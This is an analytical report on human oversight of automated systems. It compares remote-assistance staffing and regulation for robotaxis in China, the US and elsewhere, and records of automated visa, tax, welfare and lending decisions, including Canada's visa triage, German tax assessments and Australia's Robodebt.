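China will add mandatory national safety rules for autonomous vehicles on 1 July 2027. The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to show that automated systems are as safe as human drivers, and that the systems must have an override to deactivate them. The rules follow a UN regulation on automated driving, under which manufacturers demonstrate that their systems are safe. That regulation sets standards for vehicles but doesn't specify how many people an operator must employ.

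Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, provided that a person acts as "technical supervisor". This person must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres that it proposes, but doesn't have to watch it constantly. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state. The law sets no limit on vehicles per supervisor, but it requires supervisors to have technical qualifications, which could raise the hourly cost of oversight even if one supervisor covers many vehicles.

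In Japan, operators of driverless services have needed a permit from the local public safety commission since April 2023. They must appoint a supervisor, who can be in the vehicle or at a remote post with monitoring equipment. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will require a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems on journeys where nobody on board is in charge. Neither country's act sets a fixed ratio of remote staff to vehicles.

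The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. States decide whether companies may run driverless vehicles on their roads, and some add conditions. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, cites training requirements from California's motor vehicle department. It also needed a federal exemption for its vehicles. The exemption expressly permits remote assistance and imposes its own training and reporting duties. *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026) reports that federal regulators are considering whether to drop the steering wheel requirement for fully driverless vehicles. Dropping it would make vehicles cheaper to design but wouldn't change how many people have to support them.

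### Staffing in practice

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. Not every vehicle is on the road at once. If a third were charging, parked or being cleaned, each agent would cover about 29 active vehicles.

Waymo has to fill each of those 70 places day and night, or 168 hours a week. It therefore needs at least 294 people working 40-hour weeks, before counting holidays and sick leave.

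Pony AI, one of China's largest robotaxi companies, has told investors that one remote assistant can monitor 20 vehicles. In its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), its technology chief expected to reach 30 by the end of that year. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai's 7th-Generation Robotaxi Achieves Profitability in Shenzhen* reports that the company has done so. Thirty vehicles per assistant is ten times the limit in the ministry's guidelines.

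Staff time per ride is a fairer comparison than vehicles per worker, because it doesn't depend on how many cars are parked. Each week, Waymo's agents are on duty for 11,760 hours and its vehicles provide over 400,000 rides, which is at most 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride, including the agents' idle time. Pony AI reported 23 orders per vehicle per day in both Guangzhou and Shenzhen. With 30 vehicles per worker, that is 1.4 minutes per ride if vehicles operate 16 hours a day and 2.1 minutes if they operate 24.

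The two companies therefore seem to use about the same amount of remote labour per ride, although one works under guidelines that limit each remote worker to three vehicles and the other has no national limit. The comparison is rough because rides may differ in length and the companies may not count the same tasks as remote assistance. If Waymo had to keep one person on duty for every three vehicles in its fleet, it would need 1,000 workers at a time, or about 25 minutes of staff time per ride.

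### What the staff cost

The cost of remote staff per vehicle-hour is the hourly wage divided by the number of vehicles per worker. The table's figure for a Chinese remote worker, ¥50 an hour including the employer's contributions, is illustrative, not a measured wage. Its revenue figure is based on the ¥338 a day per vehicle that Pony AI reported in Shenzhen in February 2026, after discounts and refunds, which is about ¥21 an hour over an assumed 16 hours of operation.

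| Arrangement | Worker minutes per vehicle-hour | Staff cost per vehicle-hour | Share of fare revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver in the car | 60 | ¥50.00 | 237% |
| 3 vehicles per remote worker | 20 | ¥16.67 | 79% |
| 20 vehicles per remote worker | 3 | ¥2.50 | 12% |
| 30 vehicles per remote worker | 2 | ¥1.67 | 8% |
| 43 vehicles per remote worker | 1.4 | ¥1.16 | 6% |

Raising the number of vehicles per remote worker from 3 to 20 saves ¥227 per vehicle per day, while raising it from 20 to 43 saves only ¥21 more. A regulator could therefore set a limit of 20 without much harm to a company's finances, but a limit of 3 could determine whether the business is viable.

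Caixin Global's *Chinese Robotaxi Firms Race to Cut Costs* (2026) reports that Pony AI plans a robotaxi with a manufacturing cost below ¥230,000. Spread over five years, ¥230,000 is ¥126 a day. At three vehicles per worker, staff and vehicle would together cost ¥393 a day, more than the ¥338 in fares. If workers cost ¥25 an hour instead of ¥50, the total would fall to ¥259, leaving ¥79 for charging, insurance, maintenance and everything else. A fleet under the same limit could therefore lose money in a city with high wages but just about cover its costs in one with low wages, unless fares are also lower there.

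Pony AI said that its newest vehicles broke even in Guangzhou in November 2025, when they earned ¥299 a day each, and later in Shenzhen. The costs it counts include remote assistance, charging, insurance and depreciation. But 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site, points out that they exclude research at headquarters, launches in new cities and expansion abroad. The company also chose which cities and dates to report.

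Remote staff are a small expense for Pony AI as a whole. *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), its results for the third quarter of 2026, shows revenue of $44.6 million and an operating loss of $68.7 million. It had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September. If all of them had operated 16 hours a day throughout the quarter and Pony AI had paid all the remote staff at the wage in the table, those staff would have cost about $1 million at 30 vehicles per worker and $10 million at three. The extra $9 million would equal about half of its robotaxi revenue but would increase the operating loss by only 13%. A strict limit would make it much harder for Pony AI to earn a profit on each vehicle, but remote staffing isn't the reason for the company's current losses.

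Insurance premiums provide some evidence about the cost of errors. Pony AI says that its premium per vehicle fell by 19% when it renewed its policies, to about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a driver. Insurers lose money if they underestimate risk, and they lowered the price for a fleet with very few remote workers per vehicle. However, premiums mostly reflect injuries and damage, not the time that passengers and other drivers lose when a robotaxi blocks the road.

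### The Wuhan failure

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped across Wuhan, China, many of them in traffic lanes. Police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. A trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took almost two hours. Customer service didn't answer repeated calls, and about half an hour passed before an automated message in the car cited a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The car pulled off the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded.

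凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a robotaxi passenger who pressed the emergency button several times, was cut off each time, and called customer service more than 20 times before getting through. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), another passenger reached an employee within seconds of pressing the button and was able to leave the car.

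Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the most likely cause was a breakdown in communication between the vehicles and Baidu's central system, not a fault in the driving software. Later news reports also blamed the central system. By early September, Baidu had not published the exact cause or the changes it had made.

China's government reacted within weeks. In April, three agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to carry out reviews, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The authorities also stopped issuing new permits, so companies could no longer add vehicles to existing fleets, start pilot projects or expand to more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. These accounts rely on anonymous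 sources quoted by Bloomberg, and Reuters could not immediately verify the claims.

Some cities gradually resumed issuing permits after the national review ended in late June (The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026)). Momenta, a developer of driving software, received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen. In October the carmaker Xpeng got a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). Apollo Go returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan around the start of August, after four months. Some users in one of those districts could order a car but waited a long time without getting one.

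The halt may have been less strict than it sounded. Pony AI had 1,446 robotaxis on 25 March and almost twice as many by the end of September, and it says it obtained a new permit in Guangzhou in April. But it may have added most of the vehicles after the halt, sent some abroad, or counted cars that weren't yet carrying passengers.

### When many vehicles stop at once

An average ratio is a poor guide to a night like the one in Wuhan, because the vehicles all need help at once. If a company's entire fleet stops and each vehicle needs ten minutes of a remote worker's time, clearing the backlog takes ten minutes multiplied by the number of vehicles per worker, regardless of fleet size.

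A fleet of 100 cars with three vehicles per worker has about 33 people on duty, who could clear the backlog in about half an hour. With 30 vehicles per worker, clearing it would take about five hours, and with 43, more than seven. On an ordinary day, passengers might not notice the difference.

A large company has an advantage if the failure is local. If only a tenth of its vehicles stop and workers elsewhere can help, the five hours fall to 30 minutes. Even this may not be enough. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and Waymo vehicles blocked streets. Waymo later explained that its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from an agent, and that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed.

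Remote workers can't help if the link to the vehicles is down, which is probably what happened in Wuhan. The vehicle then has to get out of the way on its own. Germany's law requires this, and several of the American companies told Markey that their vehicles can do it. Waymo says its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a suitable place to pull over. If a car stops in its lane, someone has to come and move it, so the number of recovery crews nearby may matter more than the number of remote workers.

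Zoox monitors how busy its remote workers are, and when they have too much to do, it makes fewer robotaxis available, calls in more staff or transfers work to another centre. Waymo automatically reassigns work if one centre fails. China's guidelines require emergency plans and regular drills. A regulator worried about mass stoppages could go further and require each company to prove in a drill that it can clear a given number of vehicles within a set time, including with the link down. This would be a more direct test of what passengers care about than a fixed ratio of staff to vehicles, and would let companies choose between more staff and better software.

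Companies have their own financial reason to prevent shutdowns. A car that earns ¥338 a day loses about ¥40,000 in fares over a four-month shutdown. A company that moves from 20 to 30 vehicles per worker saves ¥13 per vehicle per day, as calculated earlier, and would need more than eight years to save that much per vehicle. Nothing published shows that thin staffing caused or prolonged the shutdown in Wuhan. But if cutting staff from an already low level makes a long shutdown even slightly more likely, the saving may not be worth the risk.

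### The Markey investigation

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, draws on the seven companies' letters and on follow-up questions. Its main finding is that every company refused to disclose how often its vehicles need human help. The table shows some of what they did disclose, with one-way delays in milliseconds.

| Company | Location of remote workers | Can they drive the vehicle? | Delay |
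|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 from the vehicle, 80 back to it |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 at worst |

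The companies withheld the frequency of requests for various reasons. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that it reveals little about performance, because the software resolves most requests before anyone answers. May Mobility objected that the industry has no standard way of counting requests, so the numbers could mislead. Motional instead reported that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, which doesn't show whether its vehicles need help less often.

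These objections have some merit, since a request that the software settles by itself takes up nobody's time. But they don't rule out publishing the number of requests that agents answered. By Waymo's own figures, its agents are on duty for only about 11 seconds per mile driven, which limits the time they can spend on requests. Even so, 1.8 minutes per ride could mean one long intervention or about 20 short ones, which would suggest very different levels of autonomy.

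Senator Markey's office also criticises Waymo for being the only one of the seven companies with remote workers abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replies that it trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive and leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the United States.

The delay is a weak argument against overseas staff. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established such a threshold for remote assistance. Working from the Philippines adds a tenth of a second, which is small compared with the seconds an agent needs to assess a scene. The delay would matter more if agents steered the vehicles.

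Knowledge of local rules is a better argument. Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The case shows that the software's final check can fail, even though the companies all said their software would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office asks whether the worker had an American licence or saw outdated images, but doesn't answer either question.

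A rule that all remote workers must be in the United States would probably cost little. If an agent there costs $20 an hour more than one in the Philippines, again an illustrative figure, moving 35 positions staffed around the clock would cost Waymo about $118,000 a week, or 29 cents per ride. Requiring one worker for every three vehicles would raise staff costs much more, from 73 cents to $10.50 per ride if every worker costs $25 an hour.

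### How much the rules explain

Written limits on staffing don't seem to explain how many remote workers companies employ. China's limit is three vehicles per worker, but Pony AI reports 30, close to Waymo's probable figure for vehicles on the road. Both companies say better software has reduced their need for staff. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen materially, and Pony AI attributes its improved ratio to software that can handle more complex situations.

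Wages seem to affect where companies hire more than how many people they hire. Waymo has half of its agents abroad, where wages are lower, and still has few agents per vehicle. The figures for staff time per ride show no clear sign that cheaper labour leads Chinese companies to keep more staff per vehicle than American ones, but these figures cover only one company from each country and couldn't reveal a small effect.

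Permission to remove the safety driver has a much larger effect. In the Shenzhen example, a driver in the car costs more than twice what the car earns, so no fleet could pay for itself until the city allowed cars to run without one. Permits also determine how many vehicles a company may run and where. Labour costs played no part in Apollo Go's four-month absence from Wuhan.

Differences in roads and fares complicate any comparison of costs between countries. Pony AI's vehicles earned about ¥13 to ¥15 per ride, so a minute of staff time costs a larger share of revenue than it would in a city with high fares. Companies also choose where to start, and Apollo Go returned to outlying districts of Wuhan, where the roads are simpler and its cars probably need less help. A low staffing figure from such an area wouldn't apply to the city centre.

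A city could isolate the effect of a staffing rule by raising its limit in steps, say from 10 vehicles per worker to 20 and then 30, for only part of one company's fleet. The software, wages and streets would be the same for the whole fleet. The company would have to publish how often its vehicles sent requests for help, how long they blocked the road and how many of them crashed. All seven companies refused to give Markey the first of those figures.

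## Records of automated decisions in public offices and banks

Public offices and banks have let software decide millions of cases about visas, taxes, benefits and loans. Their records show how long the decisions took and sometimes how they turned out. However, much of this software follows fixed rules that people wrote, so the records are only indirect evidence about AI that learns from data.

### Canada: software may approve but not refuse

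Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, began using software in 2018 to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India. It extended the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada in January 2022 (IRCC, 2022). Nalbandian (2021) describes the system as machine learning in *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*. The department says the system combines "advanced analytics" with rules that officers developed.

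A visa decision has two parts. Eligibility covers whether the applicant meets the conditions of the visa, for instance by being likely to leave on time. Admissibility covers reasons to keep someone out, such as a criminal record. The software sorts applications by complexity and can find routine applicants eligible by itself. Routine applicants include some people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee. An officer then checks their admissibility and makes the final decision. For everyone else, an officer decides both parts. The software can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

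IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine systems that automate part of a decision. Four of them use advanced analytics, meaning software that learns from data, and in all four an officer makes the final decision. Only two of the nine can give final approval: the electronic travel authorisation, which most visa-exempt visitors need to fly to Canada, and a temporary scheme for people fleeing Ukraine. Both follow only fixed rules that officers developed.

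The department reported that routine applications from China and India were assessed 87% faster with the software. The effect on the whole workload is smaller and depends on what "87% faster" means. If 40% of applications were routine, cutting the time for each of those by 87% would cut the average time for all applications by 35%. Processing 87% more routine applications per hour would cut the average by 19%.

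Neither reading shows how often the software approves someone whom an officer would have turned down, and no published figure seems to exist. The National Research Council reviewed the system in 2018, but according to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, that review does not cover everything in the directive on automated decisions that Canada adopted a year later. Approval rates can't replace an error count, because a rate near 100% for routine applicants may only mean that officers rarely find them inadmissible. A better test would be to send a random sample of routine applications to officers who don't know how the software rated them, and publish how often they disagreed with it.

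#### Why some rules reserve refusals for people

Like Canada, the EU and California treat approvals and refusals differently. The EU's travel authorisation scheme, ETIAS, can issue an authorisation automatically if its checks raise no alert, but officials must handle the other applications. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting software deny care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician may make that decision.

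The main reason for having an officer review refusals is that a refusal usually harms the applicant more than an approval does. If software wrongly finds an applicant eligible for a visa, there is still an officer's admissibility check and another check at the border. An applicant who is wrongly refused may miss a funeral and will have to declare the refusal in later applications. A refusal also needs reasons that a court can examine, and an officer can consider facts that the form doesn't cover.

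As with loans, wrong refusals are harder to discover than wrong approvals, because Canadian officials never learn whether a person they refused would have gone home on time. Software trained on past decisions can therefore repeat wrong refusals, with no record of outcomes to correct it.

The rule also takes little staff time where most applicants deserve approval, because people review only the minority. But the software can still do harm. Automatic approval favours people who resemble past successful applicants, and first-time travellers may wait longer for an officer. In some fields a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong refusal, as when a bank lends to someone who can't repay.

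Reserving refusals for people may also influence how they decide. *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, an article by the immigration law practice Meurrens on Immigration, suggests that an officer who knows how the software sorted an application might be swayed by that sorting. IRCC told its minister in a 2024 briefing note, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, that it trains officers to understand that the lack of an automatic approval is not a recommendation to refuse.

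When software finds some applicants eligible first, officers see a different mix of cases. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a visa, 7,000 of them deserve one, and the software finds 4,000 of those eligible. Officers then decide the other 6,000 cases, half of which deserve a refusal, compared with 30% of all applications. A higher refusal rate among the files officers read doesn't by itself show that they have become stricter, but they may come to expect a refusal when they open a file.

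### Germany's automatic tax assessments

German tax offices have been able to issue income tax assessments without any official looking at the return since 2017. The Fiscal Code allows this unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. A risk management system looks for such reasons, and the code sets conditions for it:

- The system must send a sufficient number of randomly chosen returns to officials.
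- Officials must check every return that the system picks out.
- Officials can also pick returns themselves.
- The tax authority must regularly review whether the system works.

If taxpayers explain unusual facts in a designated field of the return, an official has to consider them before the tax office makes a decision. This is a useful alternative to review on request, but it works only for people who realise that their case is unusual.

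The finance minister of Baden-Württemberg reportedly said in November 2025 that AI systems processed 18% of the state's income tax returns. When members of the state parliament asked, the ministry replied that 18% was the share of fully automated cases and that none of them involved AI (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung*, 2026). Statistics on how much AI decides by itself may include many automated systems that don't use AI.

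#### One law, different shares

The same code applies in all 16 states, but the automated share differs. *BdSt-Bearbeitungs-Check* (2025), a survey of state finance ministries by the taxpayers' association Bund der Steuerzahler, found shares from just under 20% to almost 28% in 2024. Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025) reports a lower share for that state in the same year, 15.9%. The association looked only at returns for 2023, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

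Tax offices within Berlin differ even more than the states do. Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (2025) gives the share for each office. In 2024 it ranged from 19.8% in Zehlendorf to 32.9% in Marzahn-Hellersdorf, excluding a new office for international cases. Zehlendorf is a wealthy district, where more people probably have rental or investment income that needs checking. If the mix of taxpayers can produce a 13-percentage-point gap within one city, a similar gap between two countries may have nothing to do with their oversight laws.

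Berlin's overall automated share rose from 4.4% in 2016 to 25.3% in 2024, although the basic legal permission did not change after 2017. Other legislation slowed the rise. The city's finance department listed more than 20 tax laws since 2016, including new deductions and rules against tax avoidance, that had created extra manual work, at least temporarily. The department also hadn't installed a program for analysing the automated share because it was short of staff.

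#### Whether automation made tax offices faster

Taxpayers with automated returns get their assessment in 10 to 14 days, according to Bund der Steuerzahler, while state averages for all returns ran from 39 to 54 days. But the software sends the difficult returns to officials, so the automated ones would probably have been quicker anyway.

Changes over time are more informative, and they suggest that automation had a modest effect. In Baden-Württemberg, the average processing time fell from 63 to 50 days between 2023 and 2024, while the automated share rose by only three percentage points. If the additional automated cases took 12 days instead of 63, they lowered the average by about a day and a half. Automation also gives officials more time for other returns, but the total caseload grew, so the number left to officials fell by only about 1%. Most of the 13-day drop must have had other causes.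 In Berlin, the automated share rose by four points in the same year, but the average wait grew by three days.

#### What auditors found

Audits show that human checks can be poor even when the law prescribes them. In Rhineland-Palatinate, auditors examined 488 income tax assessments that the tax offices' risk management system had chosen at random for a full check by an official. They found faults in how officials had processed 60% of them, according to Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020). The tax offices had set the tax too low by a net total of more than €175,000, or about €360 per assessment.

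A tax office can also use the random sample of returns to learn what its software misses. If officials skim those returns, they overlook errors and the software appears safer than it is. Bavaria's audit office found that the risk management system still had defects more than ten years after its introduction, and asked the government to give higher priority to projects for checking it (ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025)).

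Some evidence also favours the software. In Baden-Württemberg, the risk check could handle at most seven rental properties per taxpayer, so officials had to process the eighth and any further properties without it. Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg (2020) compared error rates with and without the check and concluded that the system basically works. However, people with eight or more properties may have harder returns, which would also produce more errors.

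Errors can persist for years if nobody changes the procedure that causes them. ORH's *Sonderausgabenabzug der Kirchensteuer* (2025) reports that Bavarian tax offices issued millions of assessments with wrong deductions for church tax, although they held all the data they needed. More of these errors hurt taxpayers than helped them, and the finance ministry had known about the problem since at least 2011. Nobody had decided to fix the procedure, and reviewers of individual returns had no power to do so.

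Outsiders can't easily check the system either, because the law keeps the system's details secret so that taxpayers can't exploit them. Lutter and Kreth (2015), commenting on the draft law on behalf of German judges' associations, objected that secret instructions would shift too much power from the legislature to the administration.

### Trelleborg and Kungsbacka

Trelleborg, a municipality in southern Sweden, began automating decisions on income support around 2017. Income support is a last-resort benefit for people who can't cover basic living costs, and most recipients must reapply monthly. Trelleborg's software compares the online application with other official records and calculates the payment by fixed rules, without learning from data. People applying for the first time still see a caseworker.

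The municipality of Trelleborg reported that applicants got an answer within about a day, instead of waiting more than a week. It also cut the number of caseworkers handling these applications, reportedly from 11 to 3, and moved staff to helping recipients find work. If all eight moved, the municipality saved no wages, and the gain depends on how many people they helped into jobs. Trelleborg said that fewer people needed the benefit afterwards, but it had reorganised its services at the same time, so the software may have contributed little to the decline.

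When Kungsbacka, a municipality near Gothenburg, tried to adopt the same model, most of its caseworkers resigned, 12 out of 16 according to press reports. Critics of the model argued that Swedish law entitles applicants to an individual assessment, and that caseworkers often discover violence at home or a child in need through a conversation about money.

Both municipalities worked under the same national laws, so the difference came from how managers introduced the system and how staff saw their jobs. A cost model based on minutes per case would have predicted similar savings in both places and left out the cost of replacing three-quarters of a team. The contrast doesn't show who was right about the quality of decisions. To find out, caseworkers would have to reassess a sample of Trelleborg's automated decisions and consider whether they would have noticed other problems in the families.

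The law was also unclear. The Local Government Act let elected committees delegate decisions to employees but did not mention software. Parliament amended it to permit automated decisions in July 2022, about five years after Trelleborg began making them. Unlike the German tax authorities, Trelleborg could not keep the details of its program secret. After a journalist requested the source code, a court ruled in 2020 that it was a public document.

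### Robodebt

The Australian government expected its Robodebt scheme to save billions of dollars by removing human checks on welfare debts. The scheme used simple arithmetic and no AI.

Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office recorded it by year. When the two didn't match, compliance officers used to investigate, and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the software sent recipients a request to explain the mismatch. If they didn't reply, or no longer had payslips from years earlier, it divided their annual income by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight.

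Suppose someone was unemployed for 13 fortnights and then earned A$2,000 in each of the next 13. They correctly reported no income while on benefits. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software counts A$13,000 of unreported income for the time they were unemployed. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, it calculates a debt of A$6,500, although they owe nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and many welfare recipients have irregular work.

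Without the investigations, the government could send far more notices, and the number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was not lawful.

In 2021, a federal judge found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people under its automated debt recovery scheme, known as Robodebt. It had collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. In 2023, a Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and heard from families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In September 2025,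 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. It put the total redress, including refunds and cancelled debts, at more than A$2.4 billion.

The government had projected that the scheme would save about A$4.7 billion. According to the Royal Commission, it instead had a net cost of about A$565 million, not counting the 2025 settlement. An hour of an officer's time for each of the 433,000 people would have cost A$26 million at an illustrative A$60 an hour, and the 2025 compensation alone is 18 times that amount. But proper checks would also have eliminated most of the expected savings, because many of the debts did not exist.

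#### What carries over to AI

Some lessons from Robodebt apply to any software that decides many cases, though it can't be used to estimate how often AI makes mistakes. The same wrong assumption affected everyone with irregular earnings, so an official who compared even a small sample of cases with payslips would have found the problem. Such an error may be harder to trace in a model that learns from data than in a formula that divides annual income by 26.

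A human sign-off alone would not have been enough, because a clerk who checked the software's arithmetic would have found it correct. The fault was in the legal and factual assumption behind the calculation. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. To catch the fault, the clerk would have needed evidence of what each person had earned in each fortnight.

Review on request did find the mistake, and from 2017 onwards members of an administrative tribunal set aside debts based on averaging. The department did not appeal those decisions, although an appeal might have produced a public precedent. People who complained could get their own debts corrected, but the department kept using the faulty software on everyone else. For review to improve a system, someone has to be responsible for checking whether one person's successful complaint applies to others.

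### Automated lending in practice

MYbank, a Chinese online bank affiliated with Ant Group, advertises its small-business loans as "3-1-0", meaning three minutes to apply, one second to approve and zero human involvement. Its software learns from data such as a shop's payment history. The company has also claimed that processing a loan costs it about ¥3, compared with ¥2,000 at a traditional bank. The cost figure depends heavily on what the company counts as processing.

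If the cost figures are roughly right, lenders automate small loans first because human review costs too much relative to the amount at risk. Suppose a lender loses the entire amount when a borrower defaults. A ¥2,000 review of a ¥10,000 loan is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of default by at least 20 percentage points. On a ¥1 million loan, a reduction of 0.2 points is enough. Many of MYbank's customers might get no loan if the law required a person to review each application.

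MYbank's annual reports show that its share of bad loans rose from about 1.5% at the end of 2021 to about 2.3% at the end of 2023, when Chinese commercial banks as a whole reported about 1.6%. MYbank lends mostly without collateral to small firms that other banks avoid, so its higher share doesn't prove that approving loans in one second causes more losses. A bank can also easily lower its share by writing off bad loans sooner or by issuing many new loans that haven't had time to go bad.

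China also has no legal category for "zero human involvement." Since 2020, its banking regulator has required banks that lend online to supplement automatic approval with a manual review process and to specify what triggers it. The slogan may be accurate for the typical loan, while people still review some applications.

German lenders also automate the clear cases. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a paper by the Berlin research institute HIIG based on interviews with people in the industry, describes a traffic light system. The bank approves green applications and rejects red ones. Yellow applications go to a risk analyst, who examines the finances and decides. Most of this software follows fixed if-then rules and does not learn from data.

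Front-desk staff can see the score but usually can't change a clear result. One adviser described parents on parental leave who would not have qualified for a mortgage under the standard procedure. A colleague understood that their income had fallen only temporarily and told the adviser to process the application manually. Another interviewee said that "at the end of the day, it's humans who make the decision", which is hard to reconcile with an automatic red light. Some employees didn't know whether their bank used fixed rules or AI.

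Unlike under Canada's visa rule, the software here can refuse applications. Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications, of which 600 are green, 250 red and 150 yellow, and an analyst needs 20 minutes to review each one. Reviewing only the yellow ones would take 50 hours. If only a person could refuse, analysts would also have to review the red ones, which would bring the total to 133 hours. Reviewing every application would take 333 hours. Requiring a person to make refusals would thus take this lender 200 fewer hours than requiring prior approval of every loan, and would cover the people with the most reason to complain.

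The interviews can't show whether the analysts' decisions are good enough to justify their time. A randomised experiment with about 140,000 applications at an American car lender provides better evidence on losses. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams found that loans approved by an algorithm were about 10% more profitable than those approved by human underwriters, and that defaults were about 7% less common. The experiment measures the lender's gain and can't show whether the people the algorithm refused would have repaid. Human judgment may also help more with an expensive mortgage for a family with an unusual income than with a standard car loan.

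### What the records leave out

Appeals could help measure errors if offices linked each appeal to how they had made the decision. Hesse's tax offices settled 331,755 objections in 2025, according to OFD Hessen's *OFD Jahresbericht 2025* (2026). That figure combines objections to assessments by officials and by software, across several kinds of tax, so it doesn't show whether people object more often to automated assessments. Even separate figures would need careful interpretation, because the automated returns are mostly simple and give people less to object to.

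Many people with a valid complaint never make one. If software wrongly refuses 100 people, 20 of them appeal and 15 win, the office will record only 15 errors. It will record fewer if it makes appeals harder. In Canada, applicants who face a refusal or a long delay often can't tell whether automated sorting played a part (New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*). Some reapply and pay the fee again, which raises the number of applications but not the number of recorded errors.

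Records of staff time are also incomplete. Berlin's finance department keeps no statistics on how much extra time its staff spend on tax returns that it can't automate. The federal government publishes only national totals for tax administration staff, and may not release a state's figures without that state's consent (Bundestag, 2025). Nobody outside the administration can therefore calculate whether the states that automate the largest share of returns need fewer officials per return.

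Automation can also move work from the office to the public. In a pilot project in Kassel, the tax office sent people a proposed assessment based on data it already held. About 75% agreed to the proposal, and five states planned to reach around 500,000 people in 2026 (Hessisches Ministerium der Finanzen's *Präsentation zum OFD-Jahresbericht 2025* (2026)). This saves most people from filing a return, but they have to check the assessment themselves. If someone agrees without noticing that a deduction is missing, they pay too much and the office still records the case as a success.

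Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the payslips that officers had previously requested from employers. If each of the 433,000 people spent five hours on this, they did about 2.2 million hours of unpaid work, about what 1,270 full-time officials do in a year. The department's accounts would have shown the shift of this work to recipients as a saving.
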